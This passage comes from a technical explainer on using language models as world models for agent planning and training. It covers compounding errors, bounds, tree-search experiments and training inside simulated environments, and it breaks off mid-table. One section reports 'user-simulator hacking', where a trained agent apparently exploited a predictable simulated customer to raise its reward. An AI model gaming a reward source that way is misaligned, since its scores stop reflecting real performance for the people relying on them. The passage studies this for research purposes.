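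One error can also cause others. In Song and Cai's example, an agent wrongly predicts that a door has opened, then plans its way into the next room. These later errors don't change the share of error-free rollouts, since the rollout already contains an error, but they can leave the final prediction much further from the truth.

The formula also counts errors that don't affect the plan. If only a quarter of the errors concern facts that the plan depends on, the rate of relevant errors is about 10 percent per step, and about 35 percent of ten-step rollouts would contain none. Small errors may also make no difference. The planner in the grid-world study by Wang and colleagues rounded predicted positions to the nearest cell, so an error of less than half a cell had no effect. Later predictions can correct other errors. If M puts the agent in the wrong part of the kitchen and the next action is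 to walk to the bin, the predicted position is right again after the walk.

### The simulation lemma

The *simulation lemma* bounds M's error in valuing a policy, given the errors in its individual predictions. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved the original version in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. When later rewards count for less than earlier ones, M's estimate of any policy's value is within ε of the true value if all M's rewards and transition probabilities are within a constant multiple of (ε/NTG)² of the true ones. N is the number of states, T is the number of steps after which further rewards hardly matter, and G is the largest total reward possible in T steps.

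Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give a sharper version. For a fixed number of steps, and with slightly simplified symbols, it is:

|V_M − V_real| ≤ H − (1 − r)(1 − (1 − e)^H) / e

- V_real is the total reward that a policy earns on average in the real environment, and V_M is what it earns inside M.
- H is the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1.
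- r is M's largest error in predicting the average reward for a step.
- e is the largest share of probability that M gives to the wrong next states, in any state.

If M predicts rewards perfectly and e is 0.01, M's estimate of a ten-step policy's total reward can be off by at most 0.44 out of a possible 10. If e is 0.4, the limit is about 7.5. An older version of the formula gives limits of 0.45 and 18. The 18 is useless because no policy can earn more than 10. The older version gets it by adding up misplaced probability at every step, even after the total has passed 100 percent.

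Planning makes the possible loss larger because the planner also uses M to choose the policy. M can undervalue the best policy by the full limit and overvalue the chosen policy by the same amount. Lobel and Parr show that the chosen policy can fall short of the best by up to twice the limit, or 0.88 in the first example.

The lemma's main weakness for a household planner is that e measures the error in the worst state. If M assigns probability 1 to a dropped apple landing in the bin and the simulator never puts it there, e is 1 and the limit is 9 out of 10, even if every other prediction is right. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023), in its version, replaces the worst error with an average over the states and actions that the policy visits inside M. A policy that never drops anything over a container would do well on this measure. This is another reason to audit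 the situations the planner will face.

### Selecting plans that look good

Suppose M accepts 90 percent of the plans that work and 10 percent of those that fail. How far to trust an accepted plan depends on how many of the candidates work:

| | 2 of 20 plans work | 2 of 200 plans work |
|---|---|---|
| Working plans that M accepts, on average | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Failing plans that M accepts, on average | 1.8 | 19.8 |
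| Share of accepted plans that work | 50% | 8% |

Odds make this easier to calculate:

odds after checking = odds before checking × (acceptance rate for working plans / acceptance rate for failing plans)

The ratio here is 90/10, or 9. Multiplying by 9 turns odds of 1 to 9 into 1 to 1, and odds of 1 to 99 into 1 to 11.

A wider search does no harm if the new plans are as good as the old ones. If 20 of 200 plans work, half of the accepted plans would still work. But a proposer that starts with its most plausible plans will probably produce worse ones as it continues. Accepting fewer failing plans then helps much more than accepting more working ones. If only 2 of 200 plans work, accepting both raises the share of accepted plans that work from 8 to 9 percent. Reducing the acceptance rate for failing plans from 10 to 1 percent instead raises that share to 48 percent.

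Picking the plan with the highest score causes a related problem. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the chosen option tends to be worse than its estimate, even if the estimates are right on average. Choosing the top score favours plans that are good, but also plans whose scores happen to be too high. If all the plans are equally good and the errors follow a normal distribution, the top score is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three plans, 1.87 with 20, and 2.75 with 200. The effect shrinks as the plans' true values move further apart, a result that still held after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in the paper's simulations.

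The curse makes the planner too optimistic, but doesn't always make it choose badly. If all the scores are equally reliable, the highest is still the best bet. Trouble starts when some are less reliable, because those are more likely to be far too high. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what one would expect beforehand. In a simple form:

adjusted score = average + reliability × (score − average)

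Suppose plans score 0.5 on average. Plan A scores 0.6 with a reliability of 0.9, and plan B scores 0.7 with a reliability of 0.3. Multiplying each plan's distance from the average by its reliability gives adjusted scores of 0.59 for A and 0.56 for B, so the planner should choose A. A builder could use an audit to estimate reliability separately for each type of action.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a more general result. It calls M *exploitable* if M ranks one policy above another when the real environment ranks them the other way round. If the candidates include every policy whose action probabilities are close to those of some starting policy, M is exploitable unless it ranks all the candidates exactly as the real environment does, or either M or the environment rates them all as equal. A short list of candidates may avoid the problem, but the paper found no general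 conditions that guarantee this. Exploitability may have little effect on planning, because the misranked policies may differ only slightly in value, or both may be too poor for the planner to choose.

Looking further ahead also increases the number of action sequences to search. With four actions available at each step, there are 4 possible sequences of one step and 256 of four steps. In the grid-world study, errors in relevant facts did more harm as the planner looked further ahead.

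### When repeated answers help

A planner can ask M the same yes-or-no question several times and take the majority answer. If five answers are independent and each is right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right when three, four or all five of them are:

0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.84

If each answer is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right 32 percent of the time, so voting lowers accuracy.

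The benefit of majority voting depends on how M's accuracy varies between questions, as well as on its average. Suppose M averages 70 percent because it answers half of the questions correctly 95 percent of the time and the other half 45 percent of the time. Taking the majority of five answers raises the first figure to 99.9 percent and lowers the second to 41 percent, so the average stays at about 70. If M always predicts that the dropped apple will be in the bin, all five answers will be wrong, and their agreement may make the prediction look more certain.

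Search can also average out random errors when it compares many predicted outcomes. In the grid-world study, Wang and colleagues found that random errors tended to cancel out, but trained networks repeated their errors from step to step, and the agent could end up going in circles. They considered the repetition less important than whether the errors affected relevant facts.

### One model as proposer and judge

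A language model that both proposes and judges plans can also make the same error in both steps. Suppose 30 of every 100 proposed plans would fail. A separate judge that catches 80 percent of failing plans, and whose errors are unrelated to the proposer's, would let 6 through. Now suppose the same model does both jobs, and 20 of the 30 failures come from a belief it also relies on when judging, such as its belief about DROP. It would miss all 20, and if it caught 80 percent of the other 10, it would let 22 through in total.

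A test on failing plans that a person wrote could miss errors that the judge shares with the proposer, because those plans may fail for reasons the judge can detect. The builder should measure how often the judge accepts plans that the proposer wrote. A second language model may not help much if it learned the same error from similar text. A simulator or a record of real transitions is more likely to catch the error.

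Song and Cai made their language-model agent reconsider its prediction or action when a small trained network predicted different changes. The combined system succeeded in 83.8 percent of tasks, compared with 66.8 percent for an agent that could replan but didn't have the network. These results come from a program that imitates GPT-4o-mini's behaviour. The network had also learned from the test environments, so the gain may come as much from its better information as from the network and the language model making independent errors.

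### Acting one step at a time

A planner can search several steps ahead, carry out only the first action, observe the result and search again. Control engineers call this *model predictive control*. The planner in the grid-world study worked this way. Its tasks took at least 11 steps, but it never looked more than four steps ahead, so errors had at most four steps to build up.

Suppose a task needs ten steps and M predicts each one correctly 90 percent of the time. A plan fixed in advance has a 35 percent chance of going entirely as predicted. If the agent observes after every action, and each wrong prediction wastes only one action, it needs about 11 actions on average to finish.

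That calculation assumes that the agent's next attempt is likely to be better. If the error is systematic, the agent may drop the apple, see that it isn't in the bin, pick it up and drop it again. In Song and Cai's example, the agent fails to walk through the closed door but may still rely on its earlier prediction that the door is open. The planner needs to record both what the agent now sees and that the prediction was wrong. It also needs to observe the relevant fact, which it can't do if the camera is pointing away from the bin.

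Replanning can't undo an irreversible action. If an agent washes a wool jumper in hot water because M wrongly predicts that it will survive, the agent will see that the jumper has shrunk, but no new plan will restore it. Kearns and Singh first worked with environments in which the starting state makes no difference to long-run average reward, so an early mistake does no permanent harm to that average. To cover other environments, they had to change their definition of the best performance an agent can expect.

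Short searches add to this risk because the harm may appear only after the last step the planner considers. Before taking an action it can't reverse, the planner should look further ahead than usual and check the key prediction with a source other than M, such as a person.

### Choosing depth and breadth

The builder can choose the search depth by setting a limit on the risk of a relevant error in a rollout, then adding up the audited rates of relevant error for the rollout's actions. The search should stop before the total exceeds the limit. The chance of at least one relevant error is never greater than this total, even if the errors are not independent. With a limit of 20 percent, the search can run for 20 steps if the error rate is 1 percent per step, four steps if it is 5 percent and two if it is 10 percent.

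For example, suppose all 12 errors in the earlier audit of 200 transitions were relevant, and the plan is to walk to the apple, pick it up, walk to the bin, open it and put the apple in. The observed error rates for these steps add up to about 6 percent, well within the limit. But the upper ends of the 95 percent intervals add up to 39 percent, so the audit is too small to show that a five-step search is safe. Any rollout that drops something over an open container exceeds the limit at that step, because M was wrong all ten times in the audit.

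To choose how widely to search, the builder needs to know what share of the proposer's plans work, and how often M accepts working plans and failing ones. The search can widen as long as accepted plans work often enough to make the failures tolerable. If attempts take little effort and can be undone, a success rate of one in 12 may be fine, since it is much better than the one in 100 without M. If a failure does serious harm, the builder might require 80 percent of accepted plans to work. If one proposal in ten works and M accepts 90 percent of the working ones, M must accept no more than 2.5 percent of the failing ones to meet that requirement. If it accepts more, the builder should narrow the search to the proposer's better ideas or find a stricter check.

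The builder should also ask M each audit question several times. If most of the answers are right and the wrong ones vary, voting is worth the extra calls. If M keeps giving the same wrong answer, the planner should get that prediction from another source before searching deeper or wider.

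## What experiments with tree search have found

In theory, search can either amplify a language model's errors or average them out. Most experiments don't show which happens because they report only how often the planner succeeded. A planner may succeed more often because search chooses better actions, even if the model's predictions are no more accurate. To interpret these results, it helps to know whether each planner gets its next states from a language model, fixed rules or the real environment.

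### Monte Carlo tree search

*Monte Carlo tree search* builds a tree in which each node is a state and each branch is an action. It usually can't try every sequence of actions, so it spends most of its effort on the branches that have looked best so far and some on branches it has rarely tried. Each round has four steps:

1. *Selection*: starting from the present state, the program follows existing branches until it reaches the end of one.
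2. *Expansion*: it adds new actions there, along with the state that M predicts after each.
3. *Simulation*: it continues from a new state, using a quick rule to pick actions, until the task ends or it reaches a limit.
4. *Back-propagation*: it uses the rewards along the path to update its estimate for every action on the path.

During selection, a common rule is to follow the action with the highest value of:

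Q(s, a) + w √(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the estimated future reward for taking action a in state s. N(s) is the number of times the program has visited the state, N(s, a) is the number of times it has tried the action there, and w sets how strongly the program favours actions it has rarely tried.

Suppose the agent is holding the apple over the open bin, and w is 1. In ten visits, the program has tried DROP seven times with an average reward of 0.6, and PUTIN three times with an average of 0.5. The formula gives about 1.17 for DROP and 1.38 for PUTIN, so the program tries PUTIN next, despite its lower average.

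This guards against giving up on a good action after a few unlucky tries, but not against a systematic error in M. If M predicts every time that DROP puts the apple in the bin, each new visit to DROP returns the same incorrect reward.

### RAP and the blocks

RAP, short for Reasoning via Planning, uses one language model to suggest or rate actions, predict states and help score them. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) tested it on maths, logic and Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of up to five blocks. In Blocksworld, a program, not the model, lists the legal moves. The model predicts what each move changes, and the program updates the state. The score combines the probability the model gives the move with the number of goal conditions met in the predicted state, plus a very large bonus if all of them are met.

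The table shows how often each method produced a correct plan, grouped by the smallest number of moves that solves the puzzle.

| Method | 2 moves (30 puzzles) | 4 moves (57 puzzles) | 6 moves (114 puzzles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, one plan | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, ten plans, at least one correct | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-4, one plan | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| RAP with LLaMA-33B, 10 rounds | 100% | 86% | 26% |
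| RAP with LLaMA-33B, 20 rounds | 100% | 88% | 42% |

With 20 rounds, RAP solved 64 percent of all the puzzles, compared with about 48 percent for GPT-4, a much stronger model. Writing ten plans instead of one barely helped LLaMA-33B, so extra attempts alone can't explain the gain. But only RAP had the list of legal moves, so some of its advantage probably comes from never making an illegal one.

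A later test used Llama-2 70B on puzzles that needed up to 12 moves. RAP raised the success rate from 8 to 65 percent when the worked examples in the prompt were as long as the puzzle, and from 5 to 51 percent when their lengths varied. On the 12-move puzzles, it solved 32 percent with examples of matching length and 9 percent with examples of varied length.

Hao and colleagues also varied the scoring on Blocksworld. RAP succeeded 88 percent of the time when the score combined the model's probability for the move with the count of goal conditions, 46 percent with only the probability, 21 percent with only the count, and 2 percent with no score. Asking the model whether each step was correct gave 14 percent when used alone, and adding it to the full score raised success only from 88 to 91 percent. Searching over predicted states was therefore of little use without a reliable way to identify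 good ones.

Search corrected some poor choices of action. In one puzzle, the model's first choice was to place the orange block on the red one, which made the other goal impossible. RAP began with the same move in its early rounds, then found an order of moves that worked.

The experiments didn't test whether search could correct a wrong state prediction. The prompt stated the rules of the puzzle and gave worked examples of each kind of move, so the predictions needed little common sense. RAP would also have had trouble recovering if the model wrongly predicted that a plan had met every goal condition. That plan would have received the bonus, and Hao and colleagues found that picking the path with the highest reward often worked best, so RAP would probably have chosen it.

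The results on maths word problems suggest that a simpler method can sometimes achieve most of the improvement that tree search does. LLaMA-33B solved 29.4 percent of the problems with one answer and 46.8 percent with a majority vote over ten. RAP solved 48.6 percent with ten rounds of search, and 51.6 percent when it also combined the answers from different rounds.

### LLM-MCTS and the house

In *Large Language Models as Commonsense Knowledge for Large-Scale Task Planning*, Zhao, Lee and Hsu (2023) gave the language model a smaller role. Their system, LLM-MCTS, works in VirtualHome, the simulated house from the apple experiment. GPT-3.5 predicts where objects are and suggests actions, but fixed rules determine what each action does. The agent's list of actions includes PUTIN and leaves out DROP, so the mistake about the apple can't arise.

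Each round of the search draws every object's location from GPT-3.5's guesses and simulates a house laid out that way. The suggested actions steer the selection step. The agent then carries out one action in the real simulator and uses what it sees to update its beliefs about where the objects are.

The evaluation used 800 tasks, such as putting an apple in the fridge, each with a limit of 30 steps. The table shows success rates in apartments like those in the example data. A new task pairs an object with a destination that the examples never combined, and each task in the last column joins two tasks that never appeared together.

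| Method | One object, familiar task | One object, new task | Two objects, new combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 acts directly | 83.4% | 74.3% | 48.2% |
| Search with GPT-3.5's guesses and suggestions | 91.4% | 88.1% | 72.6% |
| Same, but with the true locations | 94.0% | 94.3% | 78.5% |
| Same, but with every location equally likely | 3.2% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Search with GPT-3.5's guesses, no suggestions | 0% | 0% | 0% |

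Tree search helped most on harder tasks. On tasks with three objects in a new combination, it raised the success rate from 5.4 to 33.6 percent in familiar apartments and from 6.9 to 38.8 percent in unfamiliar ones.

Without GPT-3.5's suggestions, the search never succeeded. Zhao and colleagues think the main reason was the size of the search, not errors in the guesses. A house contains hundreds of objects, and a program that tries actions nearly at random will rarely find the few that earn a reward. The third row supports this, because replacing the guesses with the true locations added only about 3 to 6 points. Running the search with the true locations and no suggestions would be a more direct test. If that also failed, wrong guesses couldn't be the reason.

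The fourth row shows how badly a poor model of the state can harm planning. GPT-3.5 succeeded on 83.4 percent of familiar tasks when it acted directly. When the search treated every location as equally likely, the success rate fell to 3.2 percent, even though the planner apparently still had GPT-3.5's suggestions. The result shows that search can override good suggestions when its starting beliefs are poor, although treating all locations as equally likely isn't itself a common-sense error.

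Most of the remaining failures came from poor suggestions. For example, the agent sometimes got stuck opening and closing the microwave. Other failures came from wrong guesses about locations. Zhao and colleagues found that, because the simulation step picks actions at random, a wrong location could get a higher estimated reward than the right one and draw the search towards it. The search therefore corrected many poor suggestions but made some location errors worse. This setup couldn't test how search affects errors about the effects of actions, because the rules supplied those effects.

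A second, simpler experiment did take transitions from the language model. GPT-3.5 listed the cities that each city had direct flights to, and an ordinary search program used the lists to find a route. This worked better than asking GPT-3.5 for the whole route, both on 400 pairs of large cities and on 400 pairs of mid-sized ones. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the lists containing much less information than a table of the best next stop for every pair of cities, so the model has fewer facts to get right.

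Both methods did worse on longer routes. A route counted as correct if all its flights existed, but the experiment didn't measure whether false flights made up a larger share of the chosen routes than of the lists. I expect they would, because a search for the shortest route will favor an invented direct flight that looks like a shortcut.

### How accurate the judge has to be

Search also depends on the judge that scores its candidates. Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, varied the judge's accuracy and kept the proposer the same. The proposer, CodeLlama-13B, wrote database queries in SQL or short Python programs that solved maths problems. Chen and colleagues compared three ways to use the judge:

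- *Re-ranking* has the proposer write several complete programs and picks the one with the highest score.
- *Iterative correction* has the proposer revise its best program over several rounds.
- *Tree search* builds the program one piece at a time and scores each piece by completing the program in several ways.

The experiments first used a simulated judge with access to the right answer. It computed a correct score s between 0 and 1 for each program, then reported s with probability τ and 1 − s otherwise. If τ was 0.8, it reversed about a fifth of its scores.

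Tree search did worse than both other methods when τ was 0.8 or lower, but it improved sharply at 0.9 and began to beat them. With a judge that was always right, it solved 76.2 percent of the questions in Spider, one of the SQL test sets, compared with 71.0 percent for re-ranking.

The 90 percent threshold may not hold for a household planner, because the simulated judge made random errors and a real judge's errors may be systematic.

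Chen and colleagues then tested real language models as judges on pairs of programs, one correct and one incorrect. The table shows how often the judge scored the correct program higher. Guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time. Bird is another set of SQL questions, and GSM8K is a set of maths problems.

| Judge | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 49.4% | 62.2% |
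| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.0% | 64.3% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.5% | 76.2% | 93.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, after running the programs | 90.0% | 89.2% | 76.5% |

In half of 50 sampled mistakes on the Bird benchmark, CodeLlama-13B had preferred a SQL query that wouldn't run. Chen and colleagues therefore ran each program, rejected any that crashed, and showed the judging model the output of the rest. This made GPT-3.5 Turbo more accurate than GPT-4 Turbo on the SQL questions.

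Even with better judging, tree search scored lower than re-ranking on SQL. With a CodeLlama-13B judge that was trained for the task and could see the programs' output, tree search reached 67.5 percent on Spider and re-ranking reached 70.3 percent. Taking the proposer's most likely program without any judge gave 62.3 percent. When the judges couldn't see the output, tree search scored 55.5 to 56.2 percent, which was worse than not searching at all. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower than the other methods. It scored slightly higher than re-ranking on the maths problems, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

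These results are direct evidence that search can amplify a judge's errors. When a wrong partial program received a high score, tree search hardly explored anything else. With the best judge, re-ranking got 28 Spider questions right that tree search got wrong. In 17 of them, the judge scored a wrong program above a correct one, and in the other 11, the search ended before finding a correct program.

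Running the programs probably helps other planners too, but rejecting actions that fail wouldn't catch the mistake about DROP. To catch it, the judge would need to be given the simulator's record afterwards. The judges here are from 2024 or earlier. Newer models are probably more accurate, but their accuracy on SQL or maths wouldn't show how well they judge household plans.

### Searching over predicted web pages

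A web agent has to predict what will appear after it clicks a link or fills in a form. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces WebDreamer, a system that uses GPT-4o to make these predictions. GPT-4o proposes several actions, discards those that seem irrelevant and describes how the page would change after each of the rest. It then scores the predicted page 1 if it completes the task, 0.5 if it is on the right track and 0 if it is wrong, and the system averages the scores from several predictions. The agent carries out the highest-scoring action, looks at the real page and starts again.

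The table shows success rates on three sets of tasks, with WebDreamer looking one step ahead. VisualWebArena uses copies of websites that researchers can reset, while the other two use live websites.

| Method | VisualWebArena (233 tasks) | Online-Mind2Web (100 tasks) | Mind2Web-Live (104 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts without predicting | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| WebDreamer, GPT-4o predicts | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |
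| WebDreamer, Qwen2-VL-72B predicts | 21.0% | 31.0% | 18.3% |
| Search over real pages | 26.2% | not possible | not possible |

GPT-4o's predictions helped on all three sets of tasks, although the gain on Mind2Web-Live was only five tasks. To check whether the predictions mattered, Gu and colleagues had the judge score the proposed actions without seeing any predicted pages. On the shopping tasks in VisualWebArena, this did only slightly better than acting directly, so the predictions seem to have corrected some poor choices of action.

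Gu and colleagues measured prediction quality by whether the predictions helped the judge rank actions. With GPT-4o's predictions, the judge scored the correct action at least as high as every wrong one in 80.9 percent of 141 situations from 44 tasks. This held at every step in 52.3 percent of the tasks. Ties counted as correct, so predictions that made every action look equally good would have scored 100 percent. The figures may therefore overstate how well the predictions separated correct actions from wrong ones.

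Ties of this kind became a problem when WebDreamer looked further ahead. On Online-Mind2Web, simulating two or three steps still beat acting directly, but by a smaller margin than simulating one. Inside the simulation, GPT-4o tended to propose actions that would help with the task even if the predicted page didn't offer them, such as clicking "Add to basket" on a page with no such button. After two or three steps like this, every starting action seemed to lead towards success, and the judge had little basis for choosing between them.

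Longer searches thus made the errors larger, while looking at the real page after each action kept them from building up. Gu and colleagues note that *Web Agents with World Models* (Chae et al., 2024) also found that errors accumulated over several simulated steps. Its world model was trained on a small amount of data from the sites where the agent would act.

### Searching over real pages

The last row of the table comes from a method by Koh and colleagues (2024), which Gu and colleagues reran for comparison. The method explores by visiting pages, so every next state is real. To return to an earlier page, it resets the website and repeats the actions that led there.

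Tree search over real pages completed 61 of the 233 tasks in VisualWebArena, compared with 55 for WebDreamer and 41 for the agent that acted directly. The six-task difference doesn't measure only the harm from WebDreamer's wrong predictions, because the two methods also explore differently. Searching over real pages removes prediction errors, but the judge can still misread a page or give it the wrong score, and this comparison didn't measure how often that happened.

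Visiting real pages takes much longer than predicting them. On shopping tasks, tree search took 11.4 actions and 13 minutes on average. WebDreamer took 4.5 actions and 3 minutes, and the agent without predictions took 4.5 actions and 1.5 minutes.

An agent can't reset a live website after placing an order or creating an account. It could explore real pages when an action only displays information, and use predictions for actions that might change something. But the planner would then have to predict correctly which actions are safe to try, and a link labelled "Continue" may open another page or submit the order.

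### When correct predictions don't help

There is little direct evidence from 2026 about search with a language model's predictions. One example is the earlier comparison from *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, where the planner did far worse with a language model's predictions than with the real environment, though unreadable replies may partly explain the gap.

Another study shows that better predictions may not be enough. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models an exact copy of the environment to experiment in. At each turn, the model chose whether to try an action in the copy or carry it out for real. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake, finding a location, moving objects with a robot arm and solving Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

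When the models had access to the copy, average success fell for six of the nine, stayed the same for one and rose for two. Llama 4 Maverick had the largest drop, from 35 to 27 percent. GPT-5's average rose only from 47 to 48 percent, although its success on the frozen lake rose from 77 to 89 percent. When Qian and colleagues required the agents to simulate before acting, average performance fell further on every task.

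Some models rarely used the copy. GPT-5 tried it in only 21 percent of tasks, while Llama 4 Maverick tried it in almost all of them. Agents that simulated more often tended to succeed less often, though this may be partly because they simulated more when a task was hard. Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o to help sort the cases where simulation did harm, and found that the agents often repeated the same actions or kept planning without making progress, and sometimes misread the results.

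The experiment's turn limit may explain part of the drop. In the published algorithm, trying an action in the copy uses one of the agent's limited turns, leaving fewer for real actions. This would hurt most when the agent must simulate every action first. Counting only real actions toward the limit would remove this disadvantage.

These tasks couldn't show whether search corrects or enlarges prediction errors, because the copy made none. In a separate test, agents answering questions about images could ask Wan2.1, a video-generation model, to show what a change would look like, but this hardly affected their accuracy. Qian and colleagues report that flaws in the generated images occasionally confused the agents, but that many failures began with an unclear request from the agent.

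Neither part of the study used tree search. In RAP and WebDreamer, a program decides when to simulate, scores several actions and picks the best. In the study, the language model had to do all of this itself. Qian and colleagues recommend having agents simulate several possibilities and compare the results, because an agent that simulates only its first guess may just become more confident in it.

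## Training an agent inside a language-model simulator

A planner that searches gets new predictions from M before each decision, so correcting M also corrects the planner. But correcting M doesn't change an agent that has already trained inside it, and the agent's parameters can still contain what it learned from M's mistakes.

### How a false rule becomes a habit

The real environment here means whatever M imitates, even if that is a program like VirtualHome. When an attempt inside M ends, M or another model assigns it a reward, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's parameters to make actions from successful attempts more likely.

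One common algorithm, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt with the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the actions in that attempt more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Suppose the agent attempts the apple chore eight times, and M predicts that DROP puts the apple in the bin.

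| How the attempt ends | Attempts | Advantage inside M | Advantage in VirtualHome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP over the open bin | 4 | 0.77 | −0.38 |
| PUTIN | 1 | 0.77 | 2.65 |
| Agent never reaches the bin | 3 | −1.29 | −0.38 |

Inside M, DROP and PUTIN receive the same advantage, but the agent used DROP four times as often, so DROP's lead will probably grow. Once all eight attempts end in DROP, every reward equals the group average, so training on this task stops changing the agent and cannot make PUTIN more likely again. Choosing the plan with the highest estimated value already favours overestimated plans, and training repeats that choice thousands of times.

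The agent also spends more time in situations where M is unreliable. In the earlier audit, M got 6 percent of transitions wrong overall but was wrong about every drop over an open container. If the agent learns to finish a five-step chore with such a drop, M will be wrong on about 21 percent of the steps, even though M hasn't changed. If training continues past the drop, later predictions start from a false state.

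### Correct messages and wrong states

M has to write a message to the agent and keep track of the environment's state, and it can get one right and the other wrong. *EnvSimBench* scores the two separately on 400 recorded tool calls from 167 software environments. The table covers the 300 calls that changed the state. The last column subtracts the state score from the message score, which gives the minimum share of calls where the message was right but the state was wrong.

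| Model | Message correct | New state correct | Right message, wrong state (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 81.7% | 21.3% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.7% | 22.7% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 22.7% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.7% | 10.0% | 58.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 64.3% | 23.0% | 41.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 21.3% | 22.7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 17.3% | 0% |

MiniMax-M2.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often lost marks on the message because they omitted the formatting around it. With the other models, an agent that saw only the messages usually couldn't tell that the state was wrong. It might read that an update had succeeded, then find several steps later that M had no record of it.

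Some messages were also false. In one case, the agent submitted three wildlife observations made about 12 days apart, and the real program accepted them all. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates recorded within a minute of each other. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 rejected them for invalid latitudes, although the latitudes were valid. An agent in training would learn to avoid a call that works. In another case, DeepSeek-V3.2 was asked to analyse Toyota's shares and added a complete analysis of Sony.

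Different models sometimes made the same mistake. When the agent returned a piece of equipment, four of them recorded the same plausible but incorrect status. Replacing one language model with another may therefore not fix the error.

*EnvSimBench* tests single steps and trains no agents, so it doesn't measure how much these errors would harm a policy. It may also exaggerate the errors, because 23 to 28 percent of the failures with three or more changes involved values that the program sets as it runs, such as clock times. On the other hand, these models had the exact state and the program's code, while a simulator used for training often lacks both and must work out the state from the conversation so far. Extended reasoning raised DeepSeek's score for the new state from 10 to 19 percent, but GPT's stayed at about 23 percent.

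### A predictable customer

The clearest sign of an agent exploiting a language model during training comes from customer service. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to handle requests such as changing an order, with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer. The customer model's *temperature*, which controls how much its replies vary, was 0.1 in one run, making the replies predictable, and 1.0 in the other.

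The agent with the predictable customer earned higher rewards and improved faster. Zeng and colleagues then tested both agents on τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench, with GPT-4.1 as the customer. On the retail tasks, the score of the agent trained with the predictable customer peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent trained with the more varied customer held steady or improved, and eventually overtook it. When DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in the test as well as in training, the first agent's score didn't fall.

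Zeng and colleagues call this *user-simulator hacking*. They suggest that the agent learned to phrase its questions in ways that drew extra hints or favourable answers from DeepSeek-V3.2. They report no transcripts of this, and the agent may instead have adapted to a narrow range of replies. Either way, its training reward had become a poor predictor of how it would do with a different customer.

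The agent exploited the behaviour of a simulated conversation partner. A real database carried out the agent's actions, and the reward came from comparing the final database with the correct one, so the agent could not have earned a reward by getting M to say that an order had changed when it hadn't. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can come to depend on a language model's typical behaviour, but it doesn't show an agent learning a false physical rule.

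The GPT-4.1 customer is also simulated, so the test doesn't show how either agent would perform with people. The paper's best result, 79.5 percent on τ²-Bench, came from an agent trained with the more varied customer. But DeepSeek-V3.2 simulated the customer in both training and testing for that result, and the drop on the retail tasks had not appeared in that setup.

### Beating the real environment on office tasks

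Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, report that training in a simulator beat training in the real environment on OfficeBench, a set of tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and email. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on synthetic examples, then trained it with reinforcement learning (GRPO) on tasks that needed one application. In their system, Simia-RL, o4-mini wrote the environment's responses and decided whether each attempt had succeeded. They then tested the model on OfficeBench tasks that needed two or three applications.

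| Training | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Reinforcement learning in the real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Reinforcement learning inside o4-mini | 64.7% | 34.5% |

The baseline is fair in that both agents had the same starting point. But the percentages are consistent with test sets of only about 51 and 55 tasks. If so, the agent trained with o4-mini as the simulator solved about two more tasks in one set and three more in the other, which could easily be chance.

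If the advantage is real, it may come from better explanations of errors. OfficeBench returns short, fixed error messages, while o4-mini generated specific ones, for example that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break. A language model could add such explanations to the real environment's messages, and comparing this setup with Simia-RL would show whether simulating the environment had any benefit of its own. Simulated feedback can also be wrong, and if o4-mini had hallucinated the lunch break, the agent would have learned to avoid a free slot.

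On τ²-Bench, reinforcement learning in an environment simulated by o4-mini raised the average score of a Qwen3-8B agent from 49.3 to 51.0 percent. Li and colleagues did not compare the simulator with the benchmark's real environment, because that environment also needs a simulated customer.

### DreamGym and household tasks

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison that includes household chores. Its system, DreamGym, uses a small Llama model trained on recorded transitions, each paired with another language model's explanation of why the action led to that result. During the agent's training, the Llama model looks up similar past transitions, reasons about the action and predicts the next state and reward.

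Chen and colleagues tested each of three small agent models with two learning algorithms, GRPO and the older PPO. The table averages the six results for each environment. ALFWorld consists of household tasks, WebShop is a simulated online shop, and WebArena uses working copies of websites. The final tests took place in these environments, not in DreamGym.

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop | WebArena |
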